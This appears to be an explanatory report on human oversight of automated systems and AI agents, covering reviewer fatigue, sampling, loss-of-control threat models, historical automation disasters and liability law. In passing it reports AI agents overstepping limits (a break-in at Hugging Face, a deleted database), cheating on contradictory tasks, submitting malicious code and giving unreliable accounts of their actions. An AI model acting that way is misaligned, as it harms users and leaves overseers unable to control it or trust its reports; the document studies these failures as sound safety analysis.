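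Finally, a customer can pay for a spare supplier, or for a copy of its system in another region. During the AWS outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables elsewhere could still use them, although updates to and from Northern Virginia were delayed. InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage revived a debate among AWS users about such copies and about leaving shared cloud services altogether. A spare supplier or a second copy costs money every month but helps only on the rare day when something fails. The customer also has to keep the copies up to date and practise switching to them.

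A backup helps much less if it shares a weak point with the original. Two independent suppliers that are each down 1% of the time are down together for about 53 minutes a year. If both rely on a component that is down 0.5% of the time, they are down together for at least about 44 hours a year. Such components can be hard for customers to spot. During the first hour and a half of the AWS outage, some users of its data service Redshift could not run queries in any region of the world, because the software checked their logins in Northern Virginia.

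## Why human supervisors lose control as programs gain autonomy

Human oversight requires a person who can see what a program is doing, understand it and stop it before it does harm, and all of this gets harder as the program does more by itself. Knight Capital had people watching its router, and OpenAI's staff read an alert about their agents two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Both groups had the authority to stop the program, but neither did so in time.

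### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a task because they consider people slow and unreliable, but they leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the attention problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

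Taking over is even harder, because skills fade without practice and an operator usually has to take over when something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal operation. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. People who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a supervisor in an emergency may have only seconds. Bainbridge also reported a concern that supervisors in the early 1980s were relying on skills from years of manual work, which their successors would never acquire.

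There is some evidence of the same effect with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites a study in which clinicians' detection rate without AI support had dropped by about six percentage points after they had worked with it for three months.

A company installs a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, then asks a person to check its decisions, which Bainbridge calls an "impossible task". The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and a machine can hide a fault by compensating for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 whose autopilot made up for a failing engine. The crew did not know about the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate and the aircraft fell thousands of feet.

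An AI agent can write out its reasons, but these may be unreliable or too long for a person to read. They were unreliable when Replit's agent deleted a database, and too long to read after the Hugging Face break-in.

### An experiment on taking over

People who no longer control a process directly notice faults later and handle them worse, which engineers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Kaber and Endsley tested how much this problem depends on which tasks the person keeps. Thirty students played a simulation in which they had to eliminate as many boxes as possible before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. The work consisted of watching the screen, thinking of options, choosing one and carrying it out. Ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, divided these tasks differently between the student and the computer.

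Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them the automation failed three times, at random intervals, and the student had to work by hand for a minute.

While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes when they made the plans and the computer helped carry them out. But *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a fuller account of the research, reports that people recovered worse from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the actions for them. The arrangement that works best in normal operation may therefore make failures harder to recover from. Simply involving people more does not solve this, since performance dropped when students and the computer came up with options together.

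The trials lasted ten minutes, and the students knew something was likely to happen. A supervisor who has not seen a serious fault in months would probably do worse.

### Why nobody can check everything

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions an hour and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking an hour of the agents' work then takes just over 33 hours. The company would need 34 reviewers working at once without breaks, or about 140 employees on 40-hour weeks if the agents run day and night. Their wages could easily cancel out whatever the agents save.

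A thousand actions is not many for an autonomous program. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents. The agents used tools 2 million times in response to about 229,000 requests, or roughly nine times per request. Some programs act far too fast for any review. In the two minutes a person would need to check one trade, Knight Capital's router made about 180,000 more.

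The company could check a random 5% of the actions instead. That takes 100 minutes of work an hour, which two reviewers can manage. If 2% of all actions are wrong, the reviewers will come across about one error an hour and soon notice a problem. But the sample leaves out 95% of errors, which matters a great deal when an error is rare and serious. If an error happens *k* times, the chance that the sample includes at least one instance is 1 − 0.95ᵏ:

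| Times the error happens | Chance that a reviewer gets to see it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 59 | 95% |

An agent would have to delete 14 databases before a reviewer had an even chance of seeing one of the deletions. The reviewer might still miss the error, and unless the agent waits for approval, the review happens after the data are gone.

Two reviewers would be more useful if they checked every action that can't be undone. They can check 60 actions an hour, so this works if no more than 6% of actions are irreversible and the company can tell which ones. PocketOS could not have relied on this method, because the access key its agent used was not meant for deleting data.

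### How people supervise AI agents in practice

Programmers have used agents more than anyone else, so most of the evidence comes from them. In early 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with its models, including sessions of Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent work without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

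Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Someone who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run steps in when it goes wrong. That is plausible, but this strategy works only if the person is watching at the right moment.

In SWE-chat, an independent dataset, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work in another 45.7%, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. So these users noticed many problems, but mostly after the agent had finished its turn. That is usually soon enough to reject code, but not to recall an email. The users had all agreed to publish their sessions, so they were probably more confident than average.

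Agents often ask for permission before they run a command or open a file. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Although 57% said they watched the agent and stepped in when needed, 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was nearly as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code. Only 20% of developers kept or checked a log of what their agents did.

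Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. People who worked on safety-critical systems also reported doing this more often for most types of action. Wu and colleagues could not establish why. The difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it does not seem to be only because heavy users hear of more incidents and also approve more actions without close review.

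Finding out whether people become less careful requires observing them over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same months.

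The rise in approvals looks like fading attention, but the agents may also have improved, which would justify approving more. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, so they could not rule out improvement.

If approval is a formality, the agent is more autonomous than the company's policy specifies. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests that financial firms test for this by giving reviewers incorrect proposals that can't take effect and counting how many they catch. Ordinary customers often have much less information. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), 12 either gave users no way to monitor usage or notified them only when they had reached a limit.

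### The Uber test car in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its account of the crash in November 2019.

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded its record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. The software identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had added a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency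 braking for whenever Uber's software was driving. The warning to Vasquez sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

Vasquez had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. It named her inattention as the probable cause and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed.

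The NTSB also criticised the conditions in which Vasquez worked. In late 2017, Uber cut the number of people in each car from two to one. That person had to watch a mostly uneventful road for long periods, and Bainbridge had said in 1983 that people cannot do this. A camera in the car recorded the driver, but Uber's managers rarely looked at the footage. The NTSB listed poor supervision of drivers and the lack of measures against complacency among the contributing causes.

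In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's main examples are the Three Mile Island accident and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, whose pilots lost control after the autopilot disconnected.

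The idea fits the criminal case against Vasquez well. Uber had chosen the braking delay, disabled Volvo's system and removed the second person from the car, but only Vasquez was charged.

The moral crumple zone describes who was punished for the crash better than it describes who was at fault. Vasquez had a working brake and steering wheel, and Uber's rules prohibited phone use. The natural tendency for attention to wander on an empty road doesn't fully excuse watching a show. Uber also suffered consequences, as it ended its testing in Arizona and reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family.

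Companies don't always escape blame. The SEC fined Knight Capital rather than the technician who made the mistake, because the rule applied to brokers. A programmer who clicks "approve" on the hundredth request of the day could be in a worse position than that technician, because the record would show the approval but not that the programmer hardly had time to read the request.

### From a lapse to a lasting loss of control

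Nobody controlled the Uber car for a few seconds or Knight's router for 45 minutes, but both lapses ended. Researchers also use "loss of control" for something much worse. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) compares several definitions. The EU's code of practice for AI models refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which could cover a brief lapse. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

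The Hugging Face break-in does not meet this stricter definition, because OpenAI could still shut down its agents once it knew what they were doing. But a United Nations scientific panel treated the break-in as an early warning, according to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026).

A lasting loss of control could be active, with an AI system working against people's attempts to control it, or passive, with people no longer supervising it in any meaningful way. In a passive loss, for example, a hospital might rely on a program to plan its shifts until nobody on the staff remembers how to do it. The hospital could still switch the program off, but it would have to close wards. The fading skills that Bainbridge described and the developers' hasty approvals are evidence that people gradually move toward passive loss, but neither shows that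 they would be unable to reverse it.

### Three conditions

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for an active loss of control. An AI system must have the capability to undermine control, which includes concealing what it does, carrying out long plans and resisting attempts to stop it. It must have a propensity to use that capability, either because someone directs it to or because its training produced goals nobody intended. It must also have the opportunity, which depends on the access and permissions people give it and on how important the connected systems are.

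Bouke calculates the chance that an agent oversteps its limits on a given occasion by multiplying its propensity (the chance that it tries) by its opportunity (the chance that its surroundings let it succeed). An agent that tries 2% of the time and succeeds in half of those cases oversteps its limits 1% of the time, and halving either number would halve that risk.

It also matters whether the agent gives up. Suppose that a task is impossible within the rules and that the agent can keep trying indefinitely. If *e* is the chance on each attempt that it oversteps and *s* the chance that it stops or something stops it, and both stay constant, the chance that it eventually oversteps is

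*e* / (*e* + *s*)

If both are 1%, half of such agents eventually break out of their limits. If *s* rises to 9%, only a tenth do. The formula assumes that an agent doesn't learn from its failed attempts, but a capable one probably would. A test cited by Bouke still gives some support to the general idea. When agents facing contradictory tasks could stop and flag the task for a person, their rate of cheating fell from 54% to 9%.

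Bouke also reviewed 22 incidents reported from January 2025 to September 2026. In 13 of them the agent carried on instead of stopping, and in 20 its surroundings allowed the forbidden action to take effect. The second number is less striking because companies have little reason to publish reports of attempts they blocked.

Experts disagree widely about how likely a lasting loss of control is. Some consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others find them implausible, either because they think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about the three conditions and don't estimate a probability.

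In February 2026 they judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, partly because agents failed at long tasks and lost track of their progress. The break-in at Hugging Face that July made this description out of date. It is strong evidence that agents are becoming more capable and are willing to break rules, but weaker evidence that they would resist human control, because the agents involved showed few signs of hiding from people. Studies of human supervisors give little hope that their monitoring will catch the problem, so much depends on whether automated monitors do better.

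### Whether agents should be fully autonomous

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, argues that the risks to people grow as they hand over more control, and that partly autonomous agents offer a better balance of risk and benefit. It cites a false alarm in 1980, when US military computers reported a huge Soviet missile attack and people discovered the mistake by comparing separate warning systems. In a more recent example, the AISI test, a human maintainer rejected the malicious code that Claude Mythos 5 had submitted.

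Some argue that human checks can be useless or even harmful. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a system performed worse with a computer's help, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

Anthropic has tested the question on its own product. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks and approved or rejected the agent's requests. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures give the following breakdown:

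| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The automated check and the testers together would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone. The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

People may be more careful with their own data than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands each side blocked in this experiment, and a check that blocked everything would score 100%. The company also has an interest in the result, because agents that don't stop for approval can take on longer jobs. But the gap is very large and matches what developers told Wu and colleagues about their own habits. In August 2026 Anthropic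 made the automated check the default for Claude Code on most plans outside large organisations.

Its data also show that users scrutinise plans much more than single actions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts, but only 3% of requests to carry out a single action. Plans are easier to judge than commands, and a user may have to approve fifty commands but only one plan.

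The two positions are therefore closer than they appear. Mitchell and colleagues object to agents that nobody can constrain, while Anthropic's experiment is an argument against approving every step. A person could set an agent's limits, approve its plan and keep the power to stop it without reading each command. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that some developers already work roughly like this, overseeing the agent from when they configure it until they have checked the result. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and a single missed command might be enough to cause harm on a live system.

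## What failures and attacks have done to people

The deaths that investigators can trace most firmly to a program involved no AI. In each of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in total, flight-control software responded to a single faulty sensor, and the flight recorders preserved nearly every step. Other sectors rarely have such good evidence. When a computer failure delays treatment in a hospital, some patients who die would have died anyway, so the harm may be detectable only as a rise in deaths across many hospitals.

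### Ransomware in hospitals

Ransomware is a program that makes a victim's files unusable so that criminals can demand money to restore them. People usually choose the target, and the program then locks the files by itself. An attack can cut doctors and nurses off from patient records, scans and the systems that dispense drugs.

Health economists have often found that hospitals treat patients more than they need, so a week of reduced treatment after a ransomware attack could be harmless. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, tested whether such attacks kill patients. They identified 74 ransomware attacks that hit a total of 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021, and linked them to billing records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

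Hospitals hit by ransomware treated 17% to 24% fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Neighbouring hospitals took in most of the patients who went elsewhere, and the researchers found no rise in deaths at those neighbouring hospitals.

To measure deaths at the attacked hospitals, the researchers looked at patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, since the hospital could not have selected them in response to it. They compared these patients with people discharged in the previous five weeks. Patients still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have gone home, so the researchers measured the gap in deaths between the two groups at both attacked hospitals and hospitals not under attack, then subtracted the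 second gap from the first. The remainder is the effect of the attack, provided that the attacked and unattacked hospitals would otherwise have changed in the same way.

The size of the effect depends on the comparison. An earlier version of the study by the same three researchers, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, in *Hacked to Pieces?*, gives both results:

| Comparison hospitals | Extra deaths in hospital per 1,000 patients | Relative increase |
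|---|---|---|
| Others in the same state, outside the local area | 7.7 | 21% |
| Hospitals that criminals attacked at least five weeks later | 12 | 36% |

If attacks had no effect, a difference at least as large as the first one would still occur by chance about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. In the published version, the increase is 34% to 38%, close to the higher estimate.

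The severe attacks make a causal link more credible. In the 31 cases where news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care, the increase was between 36% and 55%. For Black patients, the increase was 62% to 73%.

However, McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. The data can't show why. The attacks may have mostly hastened deaths that were only weeks away, or more dying patients may have stayed in hospital instead of going home. A real effect could also be hard to detect among the larger number of deaths over a longer period.

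No single hospital could have detected the effect from its own figures. If a hospital has 200 patients when an attack begins and 3.3% of them would normally die there, that is six or seven deaths, though chance could easily make it four or nine. An attack that adds 12 deaths per 1,000 patients would add two or three, too few to distinguish from chance. In a 2023 article for the health news site STAT, the researchers estimated that ransomware had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021, but they could not identify which patients.

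### A death in Düsseldorf and a death in London

In September 2020 a ransomware attack crippled the university hospital in Düsseldorf. An ambulance had to take a woman who needed urgent treatment to Wuppertal instead, and she died. Prosecutors opened a negligent homicide inquiry, and DW's *Police probe lethal cyberattack on hospital* (2020) reported that the attackers might not have meant to hit the hospital.

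The prosecutor, Markus Hartmann, consulted doctors, ordered an autopsy and reconstructed the events minute by minute. He concluded that she was so ill when the ambulance collected her that she would have died at any hospital. Prosecutors could not prove that the attack had hastened her death by even a few hours, which would have been enough legally, according to a lawyer in the Wired report quoted in Schneier on Security's *On That Dusseldorf Hospital Ransomware Attack and the Resultant Death* (2020).

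The second case began on 3 June 2024, when a criminal group called Qilin attacked Synnovis, a company that runs laboratories for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. The hospitals' doctors and wards could still work, but blood tests took much longer. The attack disrupted more than 10,000 appointments. It also delayed more than 1,000 cancer treatments and more than 1,000 operations, according to The Independent's *Patient death at London hospital linked to cyber attack on NHS*. Health officials later confirmed that the attack had harmed 170 patients.

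A year after the ransomware attack, King's College Hospital's trust confirmed that one patient had died unexpectedly during it. The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death, says Britain's NHS* quotes the trust's statement, which cites "a number of contributing factors", including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. Some news reports went further than the trust and presented the delay as the sole cause.

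The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Hartmann needed proof that the woman would have lived longer without the attack, while the trust was reviewing a patient's care and only had to identify what contributed to the death. The London patient might have died even with a prompt result, but the trust's finding is the strongest published evidence linking a cyberattack to a particular person's death.

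### The blackout of August 2003

About 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power on the afternoon of 14 August 2003. A US-Canadian task force traced the blackout to the area around Cleveland, Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the power lines.

FirstEnergy's control room relied on a program to alert operators to problems on the grid. Shortly after 2:14 p.m. the program froze, and the operators saw nothing on their screens to indicate it. General Electric, which had supplied the software, needed weeks to find the fault. Two processes had tried to change the same data at once, which put the program in an endless loop.

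Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had failed to trim. As each line shut down, its load shifted to the remaining lines. Other companies phoned to report odd readings, but FirstEnergy's operators trusted their own screens, which showed no alarms. The company's computer staff knew the servers had failed. They restarted them but didn't check with the operators that the alarms were working again.

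The regional coordinator that oversaw several utilities had its own program for spotting such dangers. An analyst had turned off its automatic runs that day to correct an error and forgotten to turn them back on. At 4:05 p.m. another major line failed near Cleveland, and the collapse reached New York and Ontario within minutes. The task force concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the collapse by cutting power to some customers around Cleveland and Akron in time, but the operators did not know they needed to.

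Few of the resulting deaths were obvious at the time. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later compared deaths in New York City during the blackout with the number expected for the season and weather, and estimated about 90 extra deaths. Accidental deaths rose by 122%, with a plausible range of 28% to 287%. Deaths from disease rose by 25%, which accounts for most of the 90 because disease kills many more people than accidents do. A power cut in August stops air conditioning, lifts and medical equipment in people's homes.

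The estimate covers only one city, so the total was probably higher. It also measures the effect of the blackout, which the alarm program only helped cause. If the trees had been trimmed, or if operators had taken the phone calls seriously, the same software fault might have gone unnoticed.

### Attacks on Ukraine's grid

Attackers have twice cut off power in Ukraine. In one attack, on 23 December 2015, they broke into three regional electricity companies and operated their control systems remotely to cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours.

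On 17 December 2016, attackers hit a transmission substation outside Kyiv and cut off roughly a fifth of the city's electricity for about an hour. Unlike in the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, the malware could send the switching commands by itself. The United States blames Russian military intelligence for both attacks and charged six of its officers in 2020.

No investigator has publicly linked a death to either attack. The power cuts were short, partly because Ukrainian engineers still knew how to run the equipment by hand. Dragos, which studied the Monterrey intrusion, later argued that the 2016 attackers had intended to physically damage the grid and failed because of their own mistakes. If Dragos is right, the danger was greater than the short outage suggests.

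### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward, which made the nose more likely to rise in some manoeuvres. To counteract this, it added a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

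The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS read only one on each flight, so it could not recognise a false reading. During development, Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the tail each time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the tail again a few seconds later.

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times and the pilots pulled it back up, until they lost control and the aircraft crashed into the sea. All 189 people on board died. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The evening before, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after an extra pilot in the cockpit helped them switch off the tail's electric motor.

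Boeing then reminded airlines of the procedure for switching off the motor that moves the tail. On 10 March 2019 the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail by hand. They turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the crash killed 157 people.

MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do in response to a high reading. Investigators also blamed other factors, including poor maintenance at Lion Air, and the NTSB objected that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's actions. But nobody seriously disputes that both aircraft would have stayed in the air without MCAS's commands. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds, but this was hard to do while facing several alarms at once, and the first crew had never heard of MCAS.

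Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once per incident, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

### Driverless cars and the crashes that didn't happen

Listing only the crashes a program causes is misleading when the program replaces something more dangerous. Human drivers kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, so driverless cars could hurt people and still be an improvement.

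Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Its own researchers wrote the latest comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the researchers found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than for human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians.

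A group without ties to Waymo has since reached a similar conclusion. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) relies mainly on reports that companies must file with the federal government. Teoh and Kidd work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. The main difficulty was that companies have to report even tiny scrapes, whereas human drivers report only about half of their crashes. So the researchers read the description of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They concluded that this was the case for only 22% of 736 crashes.

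On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers in the same areas. They had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, compared with about 200 expected at the human rate. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also reports 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where there was little data, the cars crashed 4% more often.

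Crashes involving driverless cars injure people less often than those involving human drivers, partly because many driverless cars are empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 52% of driverless cars in reported crashes had no passenger. In crashes of comparable severity, someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, their figure rose to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. Jang also found that in serious rear-end collisions, the driverless car rarely hit the other vehicle from behind.

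The IIHS researchers found no fatal crashes in the federal reports on driverless and similar test vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. This is only limited reassurance, because US drivers kill about 1.25 people per 100 million miles. At that rate, 50 million miles of average human driving would lead to an expected 0.6 deaths, and slightly more than half the time there would be none. Quartz (2026) reports Waymo's own figures for over 220 million miles to March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries.

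Waymo's record is also weak evidence about other operators, because they don't publish their mileage. In 2023 a car run by its rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, probably worsening her injuries. Cruise later closed its robotaxi service.

### The school in Minab

The most disputed case involves a decision aid, a program that advises people but doesn't act. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children.

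*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, that the military still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although walls had separated it from the neighbouring base for years. An analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Planners fed the old entry into Maven, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps prepare target lists, reducing hours of work to minutes. The officials said some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. The Pentagon had also cut about 90% of the staff in several teams that worked to prevent civilian deaths, and none of those who remained had reviewed the site.

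Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the company has since added a function that checks the intelligence for inconsistencies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, but it doesn't prove a defect, since Maven may never have been meant to perform one.

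In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). On the current evidence, old data and a rushed human review explain the strike better than a malfunction does. How much the staff's trust in Maven contributed will remain unclear at least until the findings come out.

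### False fraud findings in Michigan

Programs can do serious harm without injuring anyone. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared benefit claims with employers' records and treated mismatches as possible fraud.

Many mismatches had an innocent explanation. Employers reported wages for a whole quarter, and MiDAS could spread the total evenly over all the weeks in it. Someone who lost a job halfway through a quarter and then claimed benefits appeared to be working while claiming. MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped checking. If the person didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud. For almost two years, no employee had to review that decision.

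The state demanded that people repay their benefits with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest, and it took money from their wages and tax refunds. People could also lose the benefits they were still receiving, and some went bankrupt. The agency later re-examined about 22,000 findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and reversed 93% of them.

The link between the program and the harm is unusually clear here because the state's own files recorded each decision. Even so, the errors continued for almost two years. They affected people one at a time, and each person received a letter that looked like a decision about their case alone.

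### Whether an AI agent has killed anyone

Older automation accounts for most of the confirmed deaths, nearly all of them in the two 737 MAX crashes. Attacks come next, with an estimated death toll in the dozens in American hospitals and one patient in London whose death was partly caused by an attack. As of early December 2026, no court, regulator or accident investigator is publicly known to have attributed a death to the action of an AI agent, other than weapons, which are meant to kill.

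A few deaths come close to being cases of harm by an AI agent. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 used AI to recognise objects, but it was not an AI agent and had a person behind the wheel. Several families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. These lawsuits concern what the chatbots wrote rather than actions they took, and filing a lawsuit does not establish that a chatbot caused a death.

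The documented harm from agents consists of deleted databases, leaked records, stolen money and the cost of repairing systems such as Hugging Face's. Agents may have had few chances to do worse, since most of their work so far has been in software. Those chances grow as operators connect agents to hospitals, power companies and payment systems.

A death might also go unnoticed. If an agent misplaced test results at a single hospital and two or three more patients than usual died that month, nobody would be alarmed by the number alone. The Düsseldorf prosecutor at least knew that an attack had taken place and which patient's death to investigate, but a hospital whose agent had reported the task as complete might not know that anything had gone wrong.

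## Who is liable under present law

A victim cannot sue a program, because courts recognise only human beings and organisations, such as companies and governments, as legal persons. A program also owns nothing, so it could not pay damages. The victim has to find a person or organisation behind the program and show that an existing ground of liability applies.

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" with a duty to make good the damage they cause, but the European Commission never proposed such a law. In early 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a draft statement on harm caused by AI. The group concluded that AI has no legal personality and that existing rules, especially negligence, can deal with most of the harm.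 Its statements do not bind courts, but an English judge adopted its earlier analysis of crypto-assets.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the claimant has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused harm of a kind the law compensates. The defendant can be the developer, the operator or both.

One way to think about reasonable care comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who compared the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent. Leaving the precaution out is careless if

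B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a separate backup costs $600 a year, and there is a 1% chance each year that an agent will delete a company's only copy of its data and cause a loss of $300,000. The expected loss is $3,000, so the company should have paid for the backup.

With AI agents, the probability of harm (P) is usually unknown, and it can change whenever the developer updates the model. Courts rarely do the calculation anyway, and look instead at what others in the same trade do and what warnings the defendant had. The alert that OpenAI's staff investigated two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face would therefore be useful evidence for a claimant.

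A defendant is generally liable only for kinds of harm that were foreseeable, which gives the developer of an unpredictable program a defence. A California law known as AB 316 removed part of that defence in January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used AI can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that its own conduct did not cause the harm, or that someone else shares the blame. A lawyer could use the same facts to argue either that the AI acted autonomously or that no reasonable company would have expected it to act as it did, so AB 316 may change defendants' arguments more than the outcomes of their cases.

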